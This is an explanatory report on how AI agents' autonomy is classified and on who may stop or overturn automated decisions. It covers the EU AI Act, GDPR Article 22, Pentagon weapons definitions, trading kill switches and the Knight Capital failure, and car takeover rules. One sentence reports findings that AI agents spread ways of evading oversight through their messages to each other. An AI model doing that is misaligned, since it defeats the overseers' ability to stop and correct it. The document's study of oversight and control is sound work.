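Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank software agents by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant, who can pause the agent and ask for changes while it plans and acts, but may have no way to take control. At level 4 she is an approver, whom the agent contacts only in certain situations, such as a payment above a set limit. At level 5 she is an observer, who can do little more than shut the agent down in an emergency.

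Allianz's system for German pet insurance claims is at about level 4 for the claims it passes to a person and at most level 5 for the half it processes alone.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In Project Nemo, a planner agent starts the work, so it is arguably the user of the agents that check the weather and screen for fraud. Other software could therefore give a level 4 agent every approval it asks for, with no human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive avoids this problem by defining an operator as a person.

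No law attaches duties to these five levels, but some proposals use them. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would show other developers and agents how much a given agent does without its user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turns the levels into a voluntary scheme for companies. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. The recommended controls include a kill switch for medium-risk agents and third-party validation for high-risk agents.

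ARC also scores agents from one to three on twelve other dimensions, including how reversible their actions are and whether errors can pass along a chain. A single score of three puts the agent in the high-risk tier. A claims agent with full authority to execute payments would therefore be high-risk even if a person approved each payment. The scheme also calculates an average score, but this never changes the tier. The average can reach the medium-risk cut-off of 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores two or more, and one such score already makes the agent at least medium-risk.

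### The EU sorts by use

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by what they are for. It bans some uses, imposes heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, and imposes few or no duties on most others. Autonomy is part of the Act's definition of an AI system and helps determine how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, but it does not determine whether a system is high-risk.

The EU's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, so software that only recommends a price for life insurance is high-risk. An agent that pays claims for spoiled food without asking anybody is not, because that use isn't listed. This can look odd to insurers, but the EU has a reasonable case. Refusing someone life insurance can do serious harm even though it is a single decision that a person signs, while a wrong payment for spoiled food costs the insurer at most a few hundred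 dollars.

Classification by use works less well when the use keeps changing. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, although Liu and colleagues argue that its scope fails to consider them because the EU wrote it before they were common. Its list of high-risk uses, however, is better suited to software with one fixed purpose. A general office agent might sort invoices in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon, and only the second task is on the list. The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so a loitering munition has no risk class under it.

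### What a single level hides

The Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping levels of autonomy altogether. Its main objection, in the 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, was that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels make autonomy look like handing over a complete task and suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. The board wanted designers instead to set out which functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the machine, and to let the division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved.

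The objection applies to almost every example so far. For a supervised Harop flight, an average would describe neither the search nor the strike, and the highest value would put the drone in the same class as a munition that never asks for permission. (The Pentagon issued its first directive with weapon classes a few months after the board's report. Since those classes concern one function, the selection of targets, they escape some of the criticism, but they have nothing to offer on the functions that come before it.)

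Labels also describe what designers intended. SAE assigns a level according to the role the maker designed for the driver, so a level 2 car remains level 2 while its driver is asleep. Similarly, "operator-supervised" means that the designers gave someone the ability to intervene, and the label still applies when the operator has 40 other screens to watch. An article in War on the Rocks suggests abandoning the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" because they imply continuous human oversight during an attack, which even conventional weapons don't have once fired.

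### Capability and permission

More recently, *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticizes scales for mixing up what a system can do with what people have allowed it to do. The paper was written from inside ExxonMobil, which has to approve agents for many kinds of work. It compares agents to employees such as a junior engineer, who may be able to shut down a unit but still need a signature first.

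They therefore give each agent two ratings from 1 to 5. The capability rating runs from software that recognises patterns to a system that could run an entire operation. The allowed rating describes the human role:

| Allowed level | Nickname | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Call the agent for one bounded task at a time |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice and carry out all actions themselves |
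| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise a workflow whose steps need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and limits in advance and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Mind off | Set policies and delegate the decisions |

To use the scheme, reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow. They then lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it. An insurer might find that a claims agent could handle any claim from start to finish (C4), but allow it to work only at A3, with a handler approving payments. Zheng and colleagues warn that actions at A4 may be irreversible and that failures at that level come mostly from bad goals or specifications, so people have to think carefully beforehand.

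Feng and colleagues had already argued that a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before every action. The newer paper adds a procedure for choosing the level of autonomy, but the hardest step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, depends on a questionnaire that each organisation has to supply for itself.

The two papers also disagree about weak systems. Feng and colleagues say that an agent with limited capability can safely work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues accept this in their text, but their table limits the least capable software to the lowest level of autonomy. That limit would rightly stop the insurer from connecting its scoring program to the bank. Applied strictly, it would also stop a simple program from shutting off a water valve when a sensor detects a leak, even though this should not need a person's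 approval.

Military policies mostly classify weapons by capability. According to Scharre, a weapon with an autonomous mode needs the Pentagon's review even if its other modes keep an operator in charge. There is a good reason for this rule, although it resembles the confusion that ExxonMobil's staff object to. The review takes place before the weapon reaches the field, where a commander can change permission in a second by switching a Patriot from manual to auto-fire. If reviewers looked only at the mode troops planned to use, they could approve a weapon without assessing the mode later used in battle.

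### The dispute over the Pentagon's words

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by two former Pentagon advisers, attributes part of the 2026 break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to a difference in terms. Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon prefers "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term covers a Patriot in auto-fire mode even when a crew is ready to stop it, though many people would not call that fully autonomous. A supplier and an army could therefore both accept a rule against "autonomous weapons" while having different systems in mind.

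OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named human responsibility for the use of force as one of the company's main safety principles. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says it is hard to tell what the humans will be in the loop for without seeing OpenAI's full contract with the Pentagon. It also cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers, software that screens how customers use its models, could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack.

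The Pentagon's statements are not much clearer. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, an official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Patriot and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats since the 1980s. The official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes such systems or their shots don't count as critical decisions.

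Experts disagree about how much to change the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) responds to an order to revise it within 90 days. Tan says that people routinely confuse its classes, and he would tighten the definitions but keep the structure. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* similarly found no need for a broad rewrite, but it criticized officials for starting to use new terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", that no policy defined.

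The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and rejects the yes-or-no question of whether a weapon is autonomous. It proposes asking how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. That describes weapons better, but someone would still have to decide how much discretion makes approval necessary.

### Why regulators want thresholds

The main argument for classes is that officials have to make decisions. An engineer can describe a weapon with four ratings that change from minute to minute, but an official has to decide whether it needs a permit. The rules with legal force or binding approvals mostly depend on one yes-or-no distinction of this sort. In California, it is whether a car is at level 3 or above, and in Britain, it is whether anyone needs to monitor the car. The Pentagon's flow chart is a series of yes-or-no questions.

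Simplicity also affects whether people apply a rule at all. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels because lawyers, risk staff and engineers all have to reach the same answer, and they expect reviewers to apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. The Pentagon had this problem with its first directive, which required approval for autonomous weapons but didn't prohibit them. Many officials believed it did, according to a former official whose office rewrote the directive, writing in War on the Rocks. An article in Lawfare reports that some leaders treated the extra review as a barrier to developing such weapons. The 2023 version added the flow chart, a working group to advise on which weapons need review, and a requirement to record why a weapon doesn't need it.

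A classification relevant to the right to halt would be based on whether a person can stop the system before the point of no return. An official can't determine this from a design document, because it depends on the target's speed, the state of the communications link and how busy the operator is. It is much easier to establish in advance who selects the target or whether a driver must watch the road. A regulator who classifies systems by one of these criteria instead also needs to check whether the person could intervene in time, for example through a trial with ordinary operators under realistic workloads.

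## Who may stop or overturn a civilian AI system's decisions under general law?

Suppose a faulty feed of storm data makes an insurer's AI agent refuse valid claims. A customer wants the insurer to review her claim, and a supervisor who has noticed the pattern wants to stop the agent before it refuses more. In the European Union, different laws cover these two cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets the customer contest the decision about her. That right doesn't stop the agent, so every other customer wrongly refused has to contest their own decision. The AI Act covers the supervisor's power to stop the agent, but only for some systems.

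### The right to contest one decision

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the right applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

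A company may still automate such a decision in three situations: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. (A vet's report on a dog doesn't count as its owner's health data.)

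Article 22 applies even if nobody invokes it, although it is worded as a "right". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads the article as a prohibition in principle. A company that automates a significant decision when no exception applies therefore breaks the law even if no customer objects.

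Allianz processed about half of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. A fully automated refusal would very probably fall under Article 22, because it affects the customer's rights under her contract. An insurer could argue that automation is necessary to perform the contract, but this is harder to maintain when its staff handle half of the claims. Insurers have a safer legal basis for automating payments, because Section 37 of the German Federal Data Protection Act lets them automate a decision on a claim if the decision gives the customer what she asked for.

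An insurer can therefore automate approvals fairly freely but needs another exception for refusals. The easiest way to comply is to send every likely refusal to a person. Referring only uncertain claims to a person, as Allianz does, wouldn't be enough, because a system can reject a claim with high confidence and still be wrong.

The right also works slowly. The GDPR gives a company one month to tell the customer what it has done about her request, and two more months if the case is complex.

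### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 doesn't specify which step in a process counts as the decision. The leading case on this is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

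The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, lenders had refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency, which could explain it, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

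The law can thus treat the software's output as the decision even when a person is formally in the loop. The ruling doesn't establish how closely that person must follow the output for this to happen. Suppose a claims handler agrees with 980 of 1,000 fraud flags. She may be approving them without looking, or she may be checking each one properly and finding that 98 per cent are right. An auditor can't tell which from the agreement rate, and would learn more by inserting some flags known to be wrong and counting how many she rejects.

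Guidance issued by EU data protection authorities in 2018 requires a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. A review that is only a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

### Which step of a claim is the decision?

Project Nemo runs in Australia, but suppose a German insurer copied it, including the employee who decides whether to pay. If she examines each claim properly, her decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't cover it. If she follows the fraud agent's score almost every time, the score itself may count as the automated decision under Article 22.

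This matters most when the insurer buys the fraud screening from another company, because under SCHUFA that company would need an exception too. It would have to argue that its score is necessary for somebody else's contract, or get the claimant's consent.

The weather match is a harder case because SCHUFA concerned a prediction about a person's ability to pay, whereas the weather agent only reports whether a storm hit an address. Still, a wrong match can lead to a claim being denied. British regulators have proposed reading "decision" broadly to cover any conclusion or outcome, according to the law firm Wiggin, and a failed weather match would arguably qualify. But it is unclear how the SCHUFA test applies to a chain of 50 steps in which perhaps no single step strongly influences the result, even though together they determine it completely.

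The most sensible approach is probably to treat the final refusal as the decision and let the customer challenge any step that led to it. The human who intervenes then has to examine the steps before the audit agent's summary, or she will repeat the agent's mistake. Article 22 doesn't say how far back she must look.

A later CJEU judgment makes automated decisions slightly easier to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an automated credit check had prevented a woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. A customer who learns that the insurer matched her claim to the wrong postcode can at least contest that error.

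### Britain allows more automation

The UK inherited Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in the UK's version of the regulation with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these took effect on 5 February 2026.

| | EU (Article 22) | UK (Articles 22A–22D) |
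|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Solely automated | Not defined | No "meaningful human involvement"; ministers can specify what qualifies |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law plus a substantial public interest |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision, which other GDPR articles require in the EU |

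The main difference between a British and a German insurer is that the German one has to justify automating the refusal of a claim for spoiled food, while the British one can let an AI agent refuse it without first finding a legal exception. Customers in both countries have much the same remedies afterwards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance in March 2026. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that, under the draft, a system that only applies rules a human has already set falls outside the provisions. Software that refuses every insurance claim above 500 dollars would be exempt, but an agent that judges whether a claim looks fraudulent would not. A chain may well contain both kinds of step. If the fraud judgement leads to the refusal, an insurer could hardly rely on the fixed rules elsewhere in the chain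 to claim the exemption.

The ICO also recognises in the draft that the same decision, such as an automated freeze on a bank account, can be significant for one person and trivial for another. It encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everybody unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart. That advice suits small insurance claims, since an agent usually doesn't know which customers have savings.

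The law firm Knights applies the same three tests to AI agents as to other software: the system makes a decision about someone, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. The third test may be the hardest to apply. An ICO impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

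The EU is considering amending Article 22 but had not done so by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would rewrite the right as a permission for companies to make automated decisions when one of the exceptions applies. It would also establish that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

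For *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Vorniceanu (2026) interviewed Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the change could make automation lawful merely because a company's business model depends on it. An insurer could dismiss its claims staff and then argue that it needs the agent because they are gone.

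The strictest reading of "necessary", that no human could do the job, doesn't work either. A human could decide any insurance claim, so the contract exception would never apply to claims. A better test might be how much longer customers would wait without automation.

EU governments have gone back and forth on amending Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that left the article's structure unchanged. But a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, again includes an amendment. It appears to restore the wording of a right while keeping the Commission's point about necessity.

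The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. As of 24 November, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own before talks could begin, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the 2016 text applies.

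### The power to interrupt a system

An insurer can switch off its own software whenever it likes, without needing a statute. For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes some of this control mandatory. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must build it so that people can stop it, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) must give somebody the authority to do so.

The claims agent escapes both duties, because paying insurance claims isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Awarding public benefits is. Suppose, then, that a city buys the same agent to award emergency food grants after a flood. The agent must be built so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, under the passage of Article 14 that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes. The Act goes on to list what the overseers must be able to do:

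- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A caseworker could use the fourth ability to overturn one refusal, and a supervisor could use the fifth to halt a batch. The Act requires each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue about what their product needs.

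*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares this with Article 22 of the GDPR, where the test is whether a human took part in the decision. Article 14 puts the overseer on the loop, meaning she needn't take part in every decision but must be able to intervene. The paper argues that good oversight of this kind may protect people better than a human who is merely present at each decision. That is plausible for a faulty storm feed, since someone watching all the refusals would notice a cluster that a handler looking at one file would miss. It's less plausible for a single unusual applicant, whose case wouldn't stand out in the totals.

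### Authority to stop and the duty to suspend

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer the means to stop the system. The authority to do so comes from Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article guarantees that the overseer will have the opportunity to intervene. "Support" arguably includes enough colleagues and time, but the Act sets no maximum workload and no deadline for the stop to take effect.

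It also doesn't oblige the overseer to press the button. The duty to act falls on the organisation. If the city has reason to think that using the agent according to its instructions may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the provider and the authorities without undue delay. (The authorities can also restrict a system or order its withdrawal.)

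Not every mistake triggers this duty. The Act's idea of risk comes from product safety law, where the danger has to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. If the agent wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, the city may be able to correct those refusals and keep the agent running. But if a faulty data feed makes it refuse everyone on one side of a river, the city would struggle to defend leaving it on. Officials have to use their own judgment in cases between these two.

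### Two people for a biometric match

For most high-risk systems, the Act lets the software act while a human supervises. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

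The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer adds little if both rely on the same summary. Two officers who each compare the original images will probably catch more errors than two who read the software's report, though a blurred photograph can still mislead both officers.

EU or national law can set the rule aside in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rule also doesn't cover checks that a person is who she claims to be, so a grant agent that compared an applicant's face with her passport wouldn't need two reviewers.

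### Dates and the military exclusion

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of the Omnibus, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The French technology site Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* reports that they will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The first date, 2 December, applies to the listed uses, and the second, 2 August, to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts.

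A city that introduced the grant agent today would therefore have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act wouldn't yet require a stop button.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates them. If a company sells the same image recognition software for a loitering munition and for police drones, the Act covers only the software in the police drones. The GDPR also has limits in these fields, so someone whom an army's software wrongly identifies can't rely on the GDPR's Article 22 to have a human review the identification.

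### What a stop has to achieve in a long chain

The Act requires a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state. Suppose the city's supervisor presses the stop button at 2 p.m. The agent has paid 120 of the day's 300 applicants and refused 50, whose letters are waiting in the post room's system. It has approved another 30, whose money the bank will transfer at 5 p.m., and hasn't yet looked at the other 100.

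If the button only stops the agent, the bank still makes the 30 transfers and the post room still sends the 50 refusals. If it also freezes the transfers and letters, the city can check them, but some people who qualify will have no money for dinner. Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so one can reasonably argue that such a halt is safe only if staff are ready to take over the queue, but the article doesn't state this condition. It also refers to reversing an output, which isn't the same as reversing its effects. A caseworker can change a refusal to an approval in a second, but the applicant may already have gone hungry the night before.

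*Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14 for naively assuming that people can follow what an agent does in real time and halt or reverse its actions. This is a little harsh, because one can also read the article as a condition for selling the product, under which a provider may not offer an agent for high-risk uses if it can't be stopped. The criticism is stronger for irreversible actions, such as sending an applicant's medical details to the wrong office. The only safeguard designers can add is a checkpoint before the action, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require one outside biometric identification.

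The Act is also unclear about how much of a chain counts as the "system". Software that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment is exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it profiles people. If seven suppliers each sold one of the grant agents, the maker of the weather matcher could claim this exemption, but the maker of the agent that decides on grants could not. The Act might then require a stop button for the last step but not for the step where the error began.

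A similar problem arises when the agent delegates work to other companies' software, because stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the tasks it has already handed over. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also describes findings that agents can spread ways of evading oversight through their ordinary messages to each other, so a supervisor may have to isolate several agents at once.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how public bodies oversee agents through occasional approvals within separate departments, although the agents run continuously across them. In the city, the benefits office might approve the agent's rules in spring, the IT department its access to data in summer, and the finance department its payments in autumn. Each could suspend its own part, but nobody would clearly have the authority to stop the whole chain. Article 26 requires the city to assign overseers,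 but it doesn't expressly require any of them to have authority over every department involved.

European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard for the Act's oversight rules that could settle some of these questions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that Article 14 requires the kind of oversight to depend on the risk of each action, and that no existing runtime control software can do this. An AI agent that handles grants might need approval for a refusal, a short delay before a payment and only a log entry for a weather check. An insurer or a city could write those three rules today, but the rules wouldn't catch steps that are harmful only in combination.

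## What do automated trading and driving show about halting a running system?

The AI Act doesn't specify how quickly a high-risk system must stop or what should happen to work already under way. Stock trading and automated driving have had more detailed rules for years, because software in both fields acts too fast for anyone to approve each step. A trading firm that halts its software at once can still be left with millions of dollars' worth of shares it never wanted. A car on a motorway can't just switch off, because a person or a system has to steer until it stops.

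### Limits on each order

When a trading firm wants to buy 10,000 shares, its software splits the purchase into smaller orders and sends them to one or more exchanges, which match each order with a seller. Once an order is matched, or executed, the firm owns the shares and generally can't cancel the purchase. Execution can happen within milliseconds, so the first safeguards have to work without a person.

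*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The firm's systems must block orders at prices outside a set range, orders of unusual value or size, and excessive numbers of messages. They must also count how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeats, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

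This last control, known as a throttle, would also suit a claims agent. The agent in the earlier example could pay out 25,000 dollars before its supervisor stopped it. If it disabled itself after 20 payments of up to 500 dollars, the loss couldn't exceed 10,000 dollars, even if she was away. But 20 correct payments would disable it too. After a big storm, she would have to keep turning it back on, and she might soon do so without checking the payments. The insurer could instead count only payments to recently changed accounts, which are rarer.

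The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), usually called Rule 15c3-5, requires a broker to have controls that systematically limit its financial exposure. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must refuse orders that would exceed them. They must also refuse orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

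A broker may do these checks by hand only for orders that no electronic system helps to execute, according to SEC staff guidance in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Brokers choose the dollar amounts but must be able to justify them, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

### What a kill function cancels

If a faulty algorithm stays within these limits, a person has to step in. Article 12 of the EU regulation requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange where it trades. The firm also has to know which algorithm, and which trader or client, each order came from, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

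*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, allows a trading firm to use a combination of switches and procedures as its kill function instead of a single button. One decision must still be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders at once.

The European Commission's regulation also covers the steps before and after that decision. The trader in charge of the algorithm and someone from a risk team who doesn't report to that trader both watch the trading in real time. An alert must reach them within five seconds of the event that triggers it, and they must act where necessary. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to contact whoever does. The firm also needs arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the orders and shares that remain.

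A firm may need to shut down a trading algorithm as well as cancel its open orders, because an algorithm that is still running can send new ones.

Neither step reverses a completed trade. Suppose an algorithm mistakenly orders 10,000 shares at 50 dollars each, and the firm has bought 6,000 of them when a trader uses the kill function. This cancels the order for the other 4,000, but the firm still owns the shares it bought for 300,000 dollars. If it sells them at 48 dollars each, it loses 12,000 dollars.

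An exchange can sometimes reverse trades. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel or revoke transactions when their own trading systems or volatility controls malfunction. Exchanges also need a kill function that can cancel a member's open orders, for example when a technical failure prevents the member from deleting them itself. A trading firm in that position can still get its orders cancelled, provided it can reach the exchange.

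### Pausing the whole market

A circuit breaker halts trading for everybody when prices move too far. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. If the index falls 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* also describes price bands for single shares. If a share's price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

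A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall past a set threshold, so nobody has to find out why they are falling before trading stops. But it also stops people with good reasons to trade, such as someone who needs to sell shares that afternoon to pay a bill. The thresholds are high enough that this rarely happens. According to the broker TD Ameritrade (2020), the market-wide breaker had halted trading only once, in 1997, before it did so on four days in March 2020.

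### How Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its order router on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The router split large "parent" orders into "child" orders for the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new software on it for a New York Stock Exchange programme, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and nobody had tested the old code afterwards.

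When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders with nothing to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

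Staff had some warning. From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the router or shown on the monitoring screen, so anyone watching had to know it already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

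Knight then relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers began running Power Peg as well.

Knight's team had the technical access to change the router, and 45 minutes was enough time to disconnect it, but they had no instruction to do so. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, trying to repair the system first was understandable, but it meant the halt had to wait for a diagnosis.

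Some of the controls described above would have helped much more than others. The SEC noted that the check in the first row of the table was missing. The other estimates are inferred from the SEC's figures, and the second assumes that the position grew at a steady rate.

| Control | Likely effect on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Could have stopped the excess orders almost at once |
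| Linking the account's 2 million dollar limit to the router | A halt after about one second |
| Disabling the router after a set number of repeats | A halt within seconds, depending on the number |
| Cancelling unexecuted orders | Little, unless staff also shut down the router |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | None, because the index didn't fall far enough |

An alert within five seconds, as the EU now requires, would have come after about 7,400 executions, early enough to prevent nearly all of the loss, but only if someone had been ready to act on it.

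Knight paid 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Before the accident, Knight had assessed its own controls and judged them sufficient without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. It had already lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

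### Handing over a moving car

Disconnecting a trading router leaves the firm with unwanted shares, but nobody has to control them every second. A car needs control until it stops, so the rules for automated driving specify who takes over and what the car does if nobody does.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. SAE calls the person in the driving seat a fallback-ready user because they must be ready to take over when asked. According to the regulation's introduction, reproduced by MarkLines, this person can override the system at any time.

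When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. Any film the driver is watching on the car's own screen stops at that moment. If she doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, but it may begin immediately if there is a severe failure.

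Ten seconds is longer than the two seconds some operators might have to abort a strike, but at 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation now permits, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The system therefore has to keep driving competently for about half a kilometre after it has signalled the driver to take over.

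The car stops if the person does not respond, as under Oktenli's abort rule for weapons. But stopping a car is itself a driving task, and the system has to perform it when something may already have gone wrong.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A driverless robotaxi has to handle the fallback itself by reaching a minimal risk condition, the driving industry's version of a safe state. In January 2020 the British standards body BSI defined this as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) described a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't be completed. The later definition is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a car has stopped. It is also weaker, because a car that stops just beyond a blind bend could meet it and still be in a dangerous place.

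The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out in a commentary on SAE's standard that the term covers both where the car stops and what it does while stopped. A robotaxi stopped in a lay-by with its hazard lights on poses much less risk to other drivers than one stopped without lights in the middle lane.

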